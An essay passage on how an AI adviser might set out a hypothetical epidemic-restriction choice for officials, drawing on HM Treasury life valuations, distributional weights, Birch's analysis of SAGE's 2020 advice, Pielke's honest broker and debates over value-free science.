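HM Treasury says that its values for deaths, life years and QALYs are "not intended for use in emergency or rescue contexts". They are averages of what people would pay for small changes in risk, and they do not apply to large changes. A person who would pay £20 to avoid a risk of 1 in 100,000 would not agree to die for £2m, and most people could not raise £2m to escape certain death.

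The epidemic lies in between. In a region of 2 million people, moving from A to B lowers the average resident's risk of death by 1.25 in 1,000, more than a hundred times the reduction in the survey example. At the British workplace value, that reduction is worth about £2,800 to each resident, which many households could raise with difficulty. At the US value, it is worth more than £12,000. Few people on ordinary wages could pay that, so the US figure probably no longer describes what anyone would give up. Even the British figure may not apply to frail residents, who face much larger risks than average.

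Mass death can also do harm that the same number of scattered deaths would not, for example if hospitals fill up and doctors leave the profession. That is a reason to use a higher value. But a sudden £6bn loss can also do more damage than the same loss spread over many years, because it bankrupts firms that could have survived a slow decline.

The usual defence of these values is that leaving them out is worse. HM Treasury argues that an appraisal which put no value on the risk of death would in effect treat safety as worthless. An official who rejects every such figure and then chooses B still acts as if preventing a death were worth between £0.6m and £2.67m. Every choice does therefore imply some value, but it does not follow that a value from road safety is the right one for an epidemic.

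Official values are still useful for comparison in an emergency. An official who chooses C pays about £2.67m for each further death prevented, somewhat more than the British value for a death at work. There may be good reasons to pay more in an epidemic, and others can ask the official for them afterwards.

### Age and disability

Counting years of life favours the young. It also makes every restriction look less worthwhile when an epidemic mostly kills old people. Supporters point out that someone who dies at 20 has lived less and loses far more than someone who dies at 85. Opponents reply that citizens have an equal claim to protection, however long they are likely to live.

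In April 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 because of legal and fairness problems, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, and went back to one value for all ages.

A more serious objection is that adjusting for quality of life makes a disabled person's life count for less because of the disability. If a disabled person's health scores 0.6, extending that person's life by ten years counts as six QALYs, while doing the same for someone in full health counts as ten. The Regulatory Policy Committee acknowledges that QALYs can undervalue treatments for disabled people, and for older people who may never return to full health.

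An official can accept one adjustment and reject the other. HM Treasury also recognises a value for a *statistical life year*, which counts years without adjusting for health. An adviser could show expected deaths by age group, calculate the switching values per death and per life year, and tell the official if the two lead to different options. If they do, the official has to decide whether age should matter, and the adviser should make that clear.

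### Who pays

Rich people will usually pay more than poor people for the same reduction in risk because they have more money. If an adviser valued each resident's safety at what that resident would pay, it would protect wealthy districts first. British officials avoid this by using one average value for everybody. But a pound lost by a waiter still counts the same as a pound lost by a surgeon when economic losses are added up, although the waiter will probably miss it more.

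*Distributional weights* correct for this by counting losses to poorer people more heavily. In HM Treasury's formula, a group's weight is the national median income divided by the group's median income, raised to the power of 1.3. Both incomes are first adjusted for household size and make-up. A group on half the national median gets a weight of 2<sup>1.3</sup>, or about 2.46, so a loss of £100 to that group counts as about £246. A group on twice the median gets a weight of about 0.41.

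These weights can change which option is best. In each row of the next table, one income group is assumed to bear all the extra cost of moving to a stricter option.

| Who bears the extra cost (invented cases) | Weight | Switching value, A to B | Switching value, B to C | Best option at £2.264m per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households on half the median income | 2.46 | £1.48m | £6.57m | B |
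| Households on the median income | 1 | £0.6m | £2.67m | B |
| Households on twice the median income | 0.41 | £0.24m | £1.08m | C |

At the British workplace value, C becomes the best option if well-off households bear the cost. Wage support paid for mainly by higher earners' taxes, such as a furlough scheme, moves the loss from the first row towards the last, and could make a full closure worthwhile when it otherwise would not be.

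The power of 1.3 is an estimate, based on a review of international evidence, of how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. Some people will also object on principle to counting one citizen's pound for more than another's. HM Treasury therefore requires analysts to show weighted results beside unweighted ones, and an AI adviser should do the same. The weights depend only on a group's usual income, so they do not distinguish between a small loss for every low-paid worker and six weeks without pay for a few of them.

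### Harms that resist comparison

All these methods assume that deaths and money can be compared, which some philosophers deny. Two options are *incomparable* if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

The standard argument for incomparability uses a small improvement. Suppose an official has thought hard about B and C and finds neither better. If the two were equal, making C £1m cheaper should make it the better option. Yet many people would still be unable to choose, since £1m is trivial compared with 1,500 lives and £4bn. Its proponents conclude that the options were never equal and that no exchange rate between lives and money exists.

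One reply is that the official may simply be unsure. Someone who cannot tell which of two distant hills is higher still won't know after learning that one has grown by an inch, even though both hills have definite heights. We cannot tell from the official's hesitation alone which explanation is right.

An adviser does not need to settle whether deaths and economic losses can be compared, because even people who think they can't usually accept some comparisons. Almost everyone would spend £1,000 to prevent a death, but not the region's entire income for a year. An official might be sure that preventing a death is worth more than £0.6m, which rules out A, but have no view on whether it is worth £2.67m. The adviser can then say that B and C remain and that more arithmetic will not decide between them.

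Other harms, such as the loss of liberty or of the chance to be with a dying parent, are hard to price for practical reasons. HM Treasury suggests working backwards here, by asking how large the unpriced effect would have to be to change the result. Suppose an official values preventing a death at £3m. C then beats B by £0.5bn, or £250 for each of the 2 million residents. The official can ask whether the extra restrictions under C, apart from their economic cost, are worse for the average resident than losing £250. People will disagree, but they can discuss the question without first agreeing on a price for liberty.

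### Three ways to show the choice

An adviser could combine all of this into one net total for each option. At the British workplace value, the total loss is £14.1bn under A, £9.9bn under B and £10.5bn under C. An official can read that quickly. If every department used the same value, the government would also avoid spending heavily to prevent deaths from one cause while neglecting cheaper ways to prevent deaths from another.

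Whoever chose £2.264m has largely made the decision, because the same calculation would have put A first with the NHS threshold and C first with the US value. An AI adviser may even use a value that nobody chose, since language models have their own implicit exchange rates between lives and other goods. HM Treasury does not base even ordinary spending decisions on a single total alone, because a total leaves out whatever analysts could not price and does not show who gains and who loses.

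A table of separate harms, like the one given earlier for the epidemic, avoids imposing a value but leaves the official with the hardest part of the work, weighing the harms against each other. Few people can look at £4bn and 1,500 deaths and tell whether they are being cautious or extravagant. Under time pressure, an official may choose the middle option because it is in the middle, or look only at the column their own department is responsible for.

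The best of the three is a *table with switching values*. It lists the harms separately and adds a short note below them: A is best if preventing a death is worth less than about £0.6m, C if it is worth more than about £2.7m, and B in between. The adviser can then give two or three official values for comparison, with their price years, and say whether distributional weights would change the result. The official still makes the value judgement, but only has to choose one of three ranges, which is easier than choosing an exact figure.

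HM Treasury already requires switching values for the preferred option in ordinary appraisals, so British officials should find the format familiar. It works best when people disagree about only one input. With two disputed inputs, such as the value of preventing a death and the value of a month of school, the adviser needs a grid of results. With four or five, no official could take in the results quickly, so the adviser has to pick out the one or two disagreements that would change the choice. Rounding the thresholds is also sensible, because they depend on the estimate of a 25% chance of a severe epidemic, and a figure such as £2,666,667 would suggest more precision than that estimate has.

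## Recommending an option or setting the options out

A table with switching values shows the head of the regional government the cost of each option, the likely deaths, and the values placed on a life that would favour A, B or C. The adviser could stop there or go on to recommend an option, such as B. People who study scientific advice disagree about whether advisers should do so in an emergency, and both sides can find support in what happened in Britain in 2020.

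### Three forms of advice

In a March 2021 draft of his paper on SAGE, Birch distinguishes three forms of advice by how much the adviser endorses. An adviser who gives *conditional advice* endorses no goal and says only what would follow from each option or which option would serve which goal. An adviser who gives *menu advice* endorses a goal but leaves open several ways of reaching it. An adviser who makes a *single recommendation* endorses one goal and one course of action.

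| Form | What the adviser could tell the regional government |
|---|---|
| Conditional advice | "A costs £0.5bn, with 6,000 expected deaths; B costs £2bn, with 3,500; C costs £6bn, with 2,000. If you want to keep deaths below 5,000 even in a severe epidemic, only C will do it. If you cannot afford more than £1bn, only A is possible." |
| Menu advice | "You must bring expected deaths below 4,000. Introduce either B or C." |
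| Single recommendation | "You should prevent deaths wherever that costs less than £2m each. Introduce B tonight." |

The sentence "If you value a death averted above £2.67m, choose C" is conditional advice, not a recommendation. It contains an instruction, but the adviser does not say what averting a death is worth. Two officials who value it at £1m and £5m can both accept this advice and choose differently, but they could not both accept "Choose C" on its own.

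In *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, the philosopher Carrier (2021) defends advice of this general kind. He argues that choices between social values are society's to make, and that advisers can respect this by identifying such values as separate premises.

The sentence about C assumes that the official cares only about deaths and cost, and is content to average over the mild and severe cases, as well as depending on the value it mentions. In a severe epidemic, C saves 3,600 more lives than B for the same extra £4bn, or about £1.1m per life. An official who most wanted to guard against the severe case could therefore choose C while valuing a death averted at £1.5m. The adviser should say that the threshold applies to average results.

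Conditional advice can also turn into a recommendation. If the adviser adds that Britain's workplace safety regulator uses £2.264m per death, and that B is therefore best, it has endorsed the regulator's value, even if nobody in the regional government has.

In the published version of his paper, Birch replaces the three forms with two. Advice is "normatively light" if the adviser endorses no course of action and "normatively heavy" if the adviser endorses one. He says the line between them is not sharp. The earlier three-way division is more useful for designing an AI adviser, because an official advised to choose "B or C" has much more left to decide than one advised to choose "B".

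### Widening the choice or narrowing it

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. drew a different distinction in *The Honest Broker* (2007). An *issue advocate* tries to narrow the choice to a favoured option, while an *honest broker* tries to widen it, or at least make its full extent clear, so that the people deciding can apply their own values. In Pielke's example, when a visitor asks where to eat, an advocate argues for one restaurant and an honest broker hands over a guide to all the restaurants in town.

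Pielke objects to advocates who claim that the science alone requires what they want, but not to open advocacy. He also thinks the right role depends on the dispute. More information will not settle an argument about abortion, because the two sides want different things. When a tornado is heading for a building, everyone inside wants to survive, so they need little more than information about the storm to decide what to do.

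An adviser can give conditional advice and still fail as an honest broker by leaving out an option. Someone who described A, B and C fairly but never asked whether fast testing was possible would have left the regional government with worse options than necessary. The British advisers of early 2020 made this kind of mistake.

### SAGE's advice in spring 2020

On 27 February 2020, SAGE discussed a draft paper about measures such as social distancing and asking vulnerable people to isolate. The draft said that using only some of these measures "might be the preferred outcome for the NHS", and left politicians to decide whether to start strictly or gradually. Birch classes this as conditional advice. The next draft, dated 4 March, added that SAGE had not recommended any particular measures.

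The draft of 9 March instead said that "implementing a subset of measures would be ideal". SAGE had endorsed the goal of slowing the epidemic without stopping it. Its members feared that if very strict measures stopped the virus in spring, it would return in full force when the measures ended, probably in autumn. They left ministers to choose the measures. In the draft of his paper, Birch calls this menu advice. In the published version, he dates the change earlier, to 5 March, when SAGE wrote that "the science supports" isolating people with symptoms together with their households, and isolating vulnerable people about two weeks later.

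On 16 March, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London concluded that suppression, meaning measures strict enough to make infections fall, was "the only viable strategy at the current time". They compared the number of intensive care beds with the likely demand in a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, a planning scenario at the pessimistic end of what experts think seriously possible. Even with milder measures, demand would be at least eight times supply. Suppression would mean closing schools, among other measures, for about two-thirds of the time over at least 18 months, unless a vaccine arrived sooner.

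SAGE's modelling group agreed the same day that the government should follow this strategy. SAGE itself was more cautious, advising "additional social distancing measures" as soon as possible and leaving the question of schools to its next meeting (minutes of the *Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19)*, 2020). Two days later it advised that the evidence "now supports implementing school closures on a national level" (*SAGE 17 minutes*, 2020), and schools closed on 20 March.

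In his draft, Birch calls this the only single recommendation he knows of from SAGE, but there is at least one other candidate. In the *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), from 13 March, SAGE wrote that household isolation and social distancing of elderly and vulnerable people "should be implemented soon", provided this could be done well and fairly. SAGE probably moved towards recommendations more gradually than a sequence of three forms suggests.

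Birch attributes the sudden change of strategy to a new option, which was to close schools repeatedly until a vaccine came. SAGE already knew in February that hospitals might run out of beds, but Birch found no sign that it had seriously considered this option before 16 March. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told Hallett's inquiry that his group had been slow to study lockdowns in detail because he did not know whether "such radical measures were politically acceptable". In Pielke's terms, the advisers had let the choice become too narrow. They could not have corrected that by recommending one of the same few measures more boldly or describing them more neutrally.

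### The shortlist of September 2020

By 21 September infections were rising again, and may have been doubling every seven days. In the *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020), SAGE gave ministers a shortlist of five measures to consider for immediate introduction:

- a "circuit breaker" lockdown;
- advice to work from home where possible;
- a ban on contact with other households inside the home;
- closure of bars, restaurants, indoor gyms and services such as hairdressers;
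- online teaching at universities and colleges, with few exceptions.

SAGE said the government would need a package of measures, since no single one was likely to shrink the epidemic by bringing R, the average number of people each infected person infects, below 1. It also said policymakers would have to consider separate analysis of the economic harm.

Ministers took one item from the list, the advice to work from home, and combined it with milder measures of their own, such as limiting weddings to 15 people. Infections kept rising, and at the end of October the government announced a national lockdown. Birch treats the shortlist as a clear example of menu advice in his draft but calls it a borderline case in the published version. Either way, he thinks SAGE should have been blunter, because its list allowed ministers to adopt the "consistent package" it had asked for while choosing measures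 that were foreseeably too weak.

### Whether SAGE made recommendations at all

The official position is that SAGE did not recommend policy. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which provides SAGE's secretariat, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that SAGE's role was to advise, and not "to tell decision-makers what they should do". Balancing the competing considerations in a pandemic was the job of elected politicians, who also received economic, legal and ethical advice. Ferguson likewise told a parliamentary committee in March 2020 that "SAGE does not recommend policy", although his team's paper that month had described one strategy as the only viable one.

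The position is easier to defend than it first appears, because an adviser can tell ministers how to reach a goal they have already chosen without adding one of their own. SAGE gave both a goal and a means when it advised closing schools "to prevent NHS intensive care capacity being exceeded". Ministers had themselves endorsed something close to that goal. According to the record of a government meeting about schools, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the chair opened by saying that the response would focus on protecting the NHS and public services. The chief scientific adviser then reported that London was two to three weeks from filling its intensive care units, and that closing schools would play an important role in preventing this.

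But the goal "protect the NHS" does not settle how much harm to accept in pursuing it. Somebody still had to judge that full hospitals were worse than months without school, and a minister who hears only that school closures will protect hospitals may never notice that judgement. Birch is right that in context SAGE was endorsing a course of action, but it is less clear whose values that endorsement reflected.

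### The argument for a single recommendation

Birch's draft contains an argument that advisers should go further than GO-Science allows "in extremis", when many lives are in immediate peril and no adequate plan exists. It has five premises:

1. There is no time to settle the science, compare costs and benefits, and consult the public before acting.
2. Ministers lack the expertise to work out from epidemiological data that they must act immediately.
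3. If advisers recommend nothing, ministers will find it attractive to do nothing and wait for more information.
4. If advisers offer a menu, ministers must make choices that need scientific expertise, and will lean towards whatever is politically easiest.
5. Averting a catastrophe can matter more than keeping value judgements in the hands of elected people.

He concludes that in such a situation advisers should recommend one course of action and explain as well as they can which value judgements shaped it. He accepts that this creates an *accountability gap*, in which nobody answerable to voters made the value judgement behind a decision. Voters cannot remove the advisers, and ministers can say that they only followed the science.

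The last premise draws on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that leaders may break ordinary moral rules when their whole community is in peril. Birch extends this to advisers, whose ordinary rule is to leave value judgements to politicians. Ideally, he says, the government should decide when an emergency is grave enough to set that rule aside and ask its advisers for a recommendation, so that somebody is at least accountable for creating the gap.

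The published version is weaker. Birch now says that advisers "may permissibly" make a single recommendation only if three conditions hold: they have good reason to believe that one action is the best available way to avert a terrible outcome, a neutral list that included this action would not reliably lead ministers to take it, and the outcome would be so catastrophic for the whole of society that averting it overrides the adviser's other duties.

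### Whether there is time to deliberate

In March 2020, waiting for better data made little sense. According to the *SAGE 17 minutes*, SAGE expected reliable figures on the effect of existing measures in two to three weeks, by which time hospitals would probably already be under heavy pressure. Delay was also very harmful. Later estimates cited by Birch put the total number of infections in England at 20,000 to 28,000 on 2 March and about 2 million on 23 March.

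Some deliberation is possible even in an acute crisis, although time is shortest in the first days of an unexpected one. According to one SAGE participant, the group's practice of agreeing a single view added at most two days, and Hallett considers the delay worthwhile. Governments can also have time to discuss values when they lack time to gather facts. By September 2020, ministers had had the whole summer to decide how much economic loss they would accept to avoid a second wave, and a government can make such decisions before a crisis begins.

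### Whether ministers can see the urgency for themselves

The evidence here mostly supports Birch. In notes quoted by Hallett, Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, wrote in June 2020 that Boris Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand", and in July that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". A senior civil servant said that many other ministers lacked confidence with technical material.

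A minister needs to understand doubling times to see why a week matters. If infections double every five days, a government that waits ten days will face four times as many.

However, the advisers' presentation was partly to blame. Evans points out that in late February SAGE gave its worst-case assumptions as percentages, with 80% of the population infected and 1% of those infected dying. Readers of the minutes had to work out that this meant roughly 480,000 deaths. A graph comparing milder and stricter strategies in the paper of 9 March had no scale on its vertical axis. Evans argues that ministers nonetheless had access to most of what they needed to know about the limits of the science, and that the failure was mainly political.

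An adviser can also show that a decision is urgent without recommending anything. Suppose that introducing B a week late would add 1,000 expected deaths. The adviser can list "wait a week, then B" in the table as a separate option, with 4,500 expected deaths. If waiting saves no money, and nothing the government could learn in that week would change its choice, acting now dominates waiting, and the adviser can say so without judging how much a life is worth. The premise therefore supports stating the harm of delay more than it supports choosing between B and C for the official.

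### Whether a list of options invites delay

A government meeting record published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), apparently from the days before 16 March, fits Birch's account well. Those present discussed two options. They wanted the first to start on 16 March, to give employers more time to prepare, and said they would welcome "further arguments" about the second.

But Evans recounts that on 5 March SAGE, the advisory group itself, said there were "currently no scientific grounds" for moving beyond containment, the policy of tracing and isolating individual cases. He finds the government's gradual approach consistent with the advice it received. Both the form and the content of that advice favoured waiting, so we cannot conclude from the events of early March that the form caused the delay.

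September is a better test, because by then SAGE wanted fast action. It told ministers that the sooner they acted, the fewer people would die, but they still chose only one item. Johnson had also sought other views. According to Hallett, he met "dissenting scientists" and Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist, on 20 September. A single recommendation from SAGE would have had to overcome those views too.

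Birch thinks a firm recommendation would have been harder to reject, because ministers would have been seen ignoring their own scientists. But that depends on people knowing what the advice was, and SAGE's minutes weren't published until 12 October, three weeks after it gave the advice. Critics then accused ministers of ignoring their advisers, as Civil Service World's *Ministers accused of 'ignoring own advisers' after rejecting SAGE call* reported, even though SAGE had offered only a shortlist. Publishing the advice the day it was given might have put as much pressure on ministers as wording it more strongly.

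### Whether menus ask too much of ministers

The objection to menus is convincing for the menus that SAGE wrote. In September, SAGE advised that one measure would probably not be enough, which left 26 combinations of two or more measures. It had estimated each measure's effect on R where it could, but warned that the effects might not simply add up. Ministers therefore had to judge which combinations would work, although that is a question for epidemiologists.

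A better menu would have listed complete packages. SAGE could have described three or four combinations of measures, each likely to bring R below 1, and ministers could have chosen according to whether they cared more about restaurants, universities or family visits. "Introduce either B or C" is a menu of this kind, because each option is a full plan. Hallett makes a similar recommendation for future emergencies, saying it would be useful for advisory bodies to provide "a menu of options" while politicians make the decisions. Her description doesn't require advisers to endorse a goal, so such a menu could equally be conditional advice.

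### When the recommendation is wrong

A strong recommendation helps only if it is a good one. If SAGE had told the government what to do on 9 March, it would probably have recommended against suppression. Birch concedes this and says his proposal is about the form of advice, not its content. In the published paper, he argues that SAGE's belief at that time was unjustified because SAGE had considered too few options, and that his conditions for a recommendation were therefore not met.

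That answer is fair in hindsight, but it would not have helped at the time, because advisers who are wrong usually think their belief is justified. Triggle, the BBC's health correspondent, wrote in November 2025 that key advisers had admitted underestimating the speed of transmission and overestimating their ability to control the virus. If a rule lets advisers issue instructions when they are confident, the mistakes they are confident about will have the most influence. As a safeguard, Birch proposes that advisers describe the circumstances in which their recommendation would lead to serious regret.

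SAGE was also poorly placed to recommend anything that traded health against income. According to *Bespoke science*, a paper on committees that governments set up for the pandemic, SAGE had no socioeconomic experts. Its members could justifiably say that closing schools would reduce infections, but to recommend closing them, they also needed to weigh social and economic harms that they had not studied.

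### When a catastrophe is grave enough

In the severe case, option A would kill 15,000 of the region's 2 million people, or 0.75%. SAGE's original reasonable worst-case scenario implied about 520,000 deaths in the UK, or just under 0.8% of the population. The invented epidemic could therefore be about as deadly, relative to population, as the scenario advisers faced in March 2020.

Even so, Birch's argument does not settle the choice between B and C, since both would greatly reduce the toll and neither would prevent every death. At most, it would allow the adviser to rule out A and give menu advice. An official who is especially worried about the severe case has a reason to choose C, but how much weight to give that worry against C's extra cost is again a value judgement.

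Stating the value judgement can narrow the accountability gap. Ferguson's team wrote that suppression was the only viable strategy. They could have written that they thought an overwhelmed health service was worse than closing schools for most of the next 18 months, and that anyone who agreed should choose suppression. A minister who accepted that advice would have had to defend the comparison in public. In the epidemic example, the adviser could say, "Choose B. This assumes that preventing a death is worth between £0.6m and £2.67m." This gives almost the same information as conditional advice, but an official in a hurry can act on "Choose B" without reading the rest.

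Advisers will not be able to list every value judgement they have made. Kurtulmuş, in *Science-Based Policymaking*, observes that value-laden choices in separate studies can compound or offset each other when someone combines the studies. He concludes that institutions, not individual scientists, should check these choices against voters' values.

### What changes when the adviser is an AI system

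A human committee may need a day to agree on wording, so it has to choose which form of advice to write. An AI adviser can write all three forms in seconds and search for missing options at the same time, but the official still has only ten minutes to read them. Three versions could easily be worse than one, and whoever designs the system has to decide which comes first.

Ministers' difficulty with data is a weaker argument for recommendations when the adviser is an AI, because it can answer follow-up questions at once. In 2020, SAGE's members communicated with ministers only through the chief scientific adviser and the chief medical officer, and ministers rarely challenged the science except through people in such posts. An official with an AI adviser could ask at midnight what would happen if schools closed on Monday instead of Friday.

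Patient explanation doesn't always work, though. According to Hallett, Vallance explained the different kinds of Covid test to Johnson more than once, and noted that "he holds it in his head for a session and then it goes". An official who does not understand doubling times may not know to ask about them, so the adviser should say, without being asked, what harm waiting would cause.

Waiting is also attractive to officials advised by an AI, and an AI's recommendation may do less to overcome this than one from scientists. Birch expects ministers to obey their scientists partly because defying them would look bad. Rejecting an AI's advice need not look bad, because the AI cannot resign in protest or tell a committee what it advised, although the government could keep and publish the advice. An official who dislikes the recommendation can also rephrase the question or ask a different model.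 Other officials may follow the recommendation too readily, since experiments have found that people sometimes accept machine advice that is wrong.

The accountability gap is wider when the adviser is an AI. Vallance was not elected, but he held a public post that he could lose, and he had to explain himself at press conferences and under questioning at the Inquiry. An AI adviser holds no such post, and its developers may be in another country and may never have heard of the region. Birch's suggestion that the government should decide when to ask for a recommendation is easy to apply here, because the official can ask the system for one and the system can record the request. Letting the system decide for itself when an emergency is grave enough to start making recommendations would be much riskier.

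An AI adviser could improve on SAGE by reading economic as well as epidemiological evidence, so it need not recommend closures without knowing their economic effects. But many governments may use the same model. In March 2020, different countries had different advisers and tried different policies, so researchers could later compare Denmark with Sweden. If one model had given 50 governments advice based on SAGE's view of 9 March, they could all have made the same mistake in the same week.

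Conditional advice does not remove that risk, because an error about infections would still reach everyone. But it does let governments with different values make different choices. Governments may also choose differently for local reasons that no model includes. For example, according to the meeting record published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the Scottish government was inclined to advise against gatherings of more than 500 people so that frontline emergency workers could concentrate on the response.

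### The best case for each form

Conditional advice works best when reasonable officials would disagree about the choice even if they agreed on every fact, as they would over B and C. British and American official values for preventing a death fall on opposite sides of £2.67m, so an adviser who picked one option would be settling a dispute that the evidence leaves open. An official who chooses C after reading the threshold can tell voters that the government thinks preventing a death is worth that much, and voters can object. This is a better public reason than "the system recommended it". An adviser can leave the values open and still give one clear account of the facts, even though the usual complaint is that officials want an answer. Hallett reports that Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, predicted that a prime minister faced with a range of scientific opinions would simply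 ask which one to listen to, but he was talking about conflicting views of the facts.

Menu advice suits a government that has already settled its goal and can reach it in several ways. If the regional government has promised to keep expected deaths below 4,000, the adviser can drop A and concentrate on different versions of B and C, with and without wage support. The choice among these depends partly on things officials know, such as which employers will cooperate and what the police can enforce. Each plan on the menu should be enough to meet the goal on its own, so that an official who picks the easiest one still meets it.

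The case for recommending a single option is strongest when almost nobody's values would favour another. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a dam will fail tonight and kill 2,000 people in the valley below. Evacuating the valley would cost £4m and prevent about 200 expected deaths, or £20,000 per death prevented. Every official value now used for preventing a death is many times higher. An adviser that replied with a balanced list of considerations would waste minutes people need to get out. Recommending immediate evacuation involves a value judgement, but nearly every voter in the valley would share it.

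The same test can guide an AI adviser in less obvious cases. The adviser should compare the switching value with the range of values that responsible officials hold, and recommend an option only if it is best at every value in that range. In the epidemic example, the best option changes within the range, so the adviser should give the thresholds and the consequences of delay. If the official then asks which option to choose, the adviser can answer that B is best at the British workplace value of £2.264m, and that C would be best above £2.67m. An official who gets no answer may well ask another system that replies "B" without giving a reason.

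## Whether a description of options can be neutral

An adviser who gives conditional advice still has to choose which facts to give and how to word them, even though such advice seems to leave every value judgement to the official. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether anyone can make those choices without relying on their own values.

### The value-free ideal

The *value-free ideal* holds that moral, social and political values should play no part when scientists judge what their evidence shows. Douglas explains in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that the ideal's defenders still allow such values to guide which questions scientists study, what scientists may do to human subjects, and how society uses the results. An adviser who followed the ideal would estimate deaths and costs without considering what anyone might do with the estimates.

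Birch separates neutrality from independence. Neutral advice takes no side on politically contested value judgements, such as how much to spend to save a life, while independent advice is free of undue political influence. Advice can have either quality without the other. A scientist whom no politician has pressured may still let a view about school closures affect a forecast, and a committee that clears every draft with the minister's office may still take no side on the value of a life.

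SAGE seems to have aimed at neutrality in early 2020. All three drafts of its paper on social distancing stated that they did not cover "economic, operational or policy considerations".

### How the harm from errors affects the evidence

The best-known argument against the ideal comes from the philosopher Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists who accept or reject one have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A chemist needs very strong evidence before declaring that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient. A factory inspector can accept a batch of belt buckles on much weaker evidence, because a faulty buckle does little harm.

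In the epidemic example, the chance of a mild course is 75%. Suppose the adviser considers this high enough to write "the epidemic will be mild" and leave out the severe case. Moving from A to B then seems to cost £1.5m per death prevented instead of £600,000. An official who would spend £1m to prevent a death therefore chooses A, and if the epidemic turns out to be severe, 7,000 more people die than under B. By treating 75% as enough, the adviser has accepted that risk on the official's behalf.

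Douglas argues that such judgements begin earlier, when scientists record their data. In a study published in 1978, researchers fed rats different doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups looked at the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Calling too few of the doubtful slides cancerous makes dioxin look safer than it is, which leads to weak regulation, while calling too many cancerous makes it look more dangerous than it is, which leads to needless costs for companies. In the 1990s, an industry-sponsored re-examination helped weaken water-quality standards in the US state of Maine.

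Officials who count deaths in an epidemic face similar doubtful cases. If a patient with advanced heart failure catches the infection and dies, they must decide whether to count the infection as the cause. Closures look more worthwhile if officials count all such deaths than if they count none.

Douglas thinks values do not affect a finding when there is hardly any uncertainty or when nobody could foresee what an error would lead to. But neither condition is common in an acute crisis, when the evidence is thin and everyone knows what decision depends on it.

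### Reporting probabilities instead

Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate children needs to be surer of this than a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, that may suit one of them and mislead the other. If the scientist gives both the same probability, each can decide according to what a mistake would mean for their own patients.

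The epidemic table follows Jeffrey's advice by listing deaths in two columns. A cautious official and a bold one can therefore use the same 25%.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 25% accepts the hypothesis that it is 25%, and must still decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he listed the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and conceded that these might be fatal to it. Douglas thinks that estimates of uncertainty move the value judgement back one level, where it is harder to see. Uncertainty can also be hard to estimate. For example, epidemiologists often take causes of death from death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows exactly how unreliable.

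Other defenders of the ideal recommend weakening a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. Instead of 25%, the adviser could report "between 5% and 60%". That is more honest if the evidence is poor, but a range can be too wide to be useful, and someone has to decide how wide it needs to be. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but concludes that people who advise policymakers must still make value judgements for practical reasons. For example, an adviser with one line to describe a 25% chance of disaster must choose between "unlikely" and "a serious possibility", and the two phrases will worry an official to different degrees.

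Rudner's objection is sound, but it often makes no difference to the decision. At the British workplace value of £2.264m per death, option B is best as long as the chance of a severe epidemic is below about 35%. If the evidence supports any figure from 20% to 30%, option B is best whichever figure the adviser chooses. If the range is 20% to 50%, the adviser's choice can change which option is best, and the adviser should tell the official so. An adviser can run this check without settling whether science is ever free of values.

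### Choices inside a list of options

Even if everyone agreed on the probabilities, the adviser would still have to describe the options. Every statement about the epidemic example in the next table is true, assuming as before that the region has 2 million residents.

| What the adviser chooses | Wording that favours A | Wording that favours C |
|---|---|---|
| Which option to compare with | "C costs £5.5bn more than A." | "A leads to 4,000 more deaths than C." |
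| Numbers or percentages | "Even in a severe epidemic, 99.25% of residents survive under A." | "In a severe epidemic, A leads to 15,000 deaths." |
| Total or individual cost | "C costs £6bn." | "C costs each resident about £71 a day for six weeks." |
| What to call option C | "A total shutdown" | "A six-week pause" |

The comparison in the first row depends on the *baseline*, the option against which the adviser measures the others. Officials often use the current policy as the baseline. If the region already has light measures, option A seems to cost nothing and cause no deaths, because the table shows only what B and C would change. The adviser can avoid this by giving the total deaths and costs of every option, including the current one.

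Adding an option to the list can also change how moderate the others look. Suppose the adviser adds option E, a ten-week closure and curfew costing £15bn in total. Hardly anyone would choose it, but C looks less drastic beside it. Adding an even lighter version of A would make C look more drastic. Both additions may be reasonable, since officials should know the full range, but the adviser should be able to explain why each option is included.

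The adviser must also put the options in some order. The epidemic table starts with the cheapest option, A. Ordering by deaths, from fewest to most, would put C first. Neither order is more neutral than the other, and a random order would be harder to read.

A time horizon that seems natural can also favour an option. People who die of an infection often die several weeks after catching it, so a table that ended with the six-week closure would include all the harm C causes but leave out some of the deaths it prevents.

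Single words can imply a judgement too. On 3 February 2020, SAGE noted that preventing imported infections "would require draconian and coordinated measures". Birch does not read "draconian" as fully neutral, because it suggests that closing the borders would be excessive. SAGE's members may only have meant "very strict", but a minister would probably have heard disapproval. SAGE could have named the measures instead, such as a ban on nearly all arrivals.

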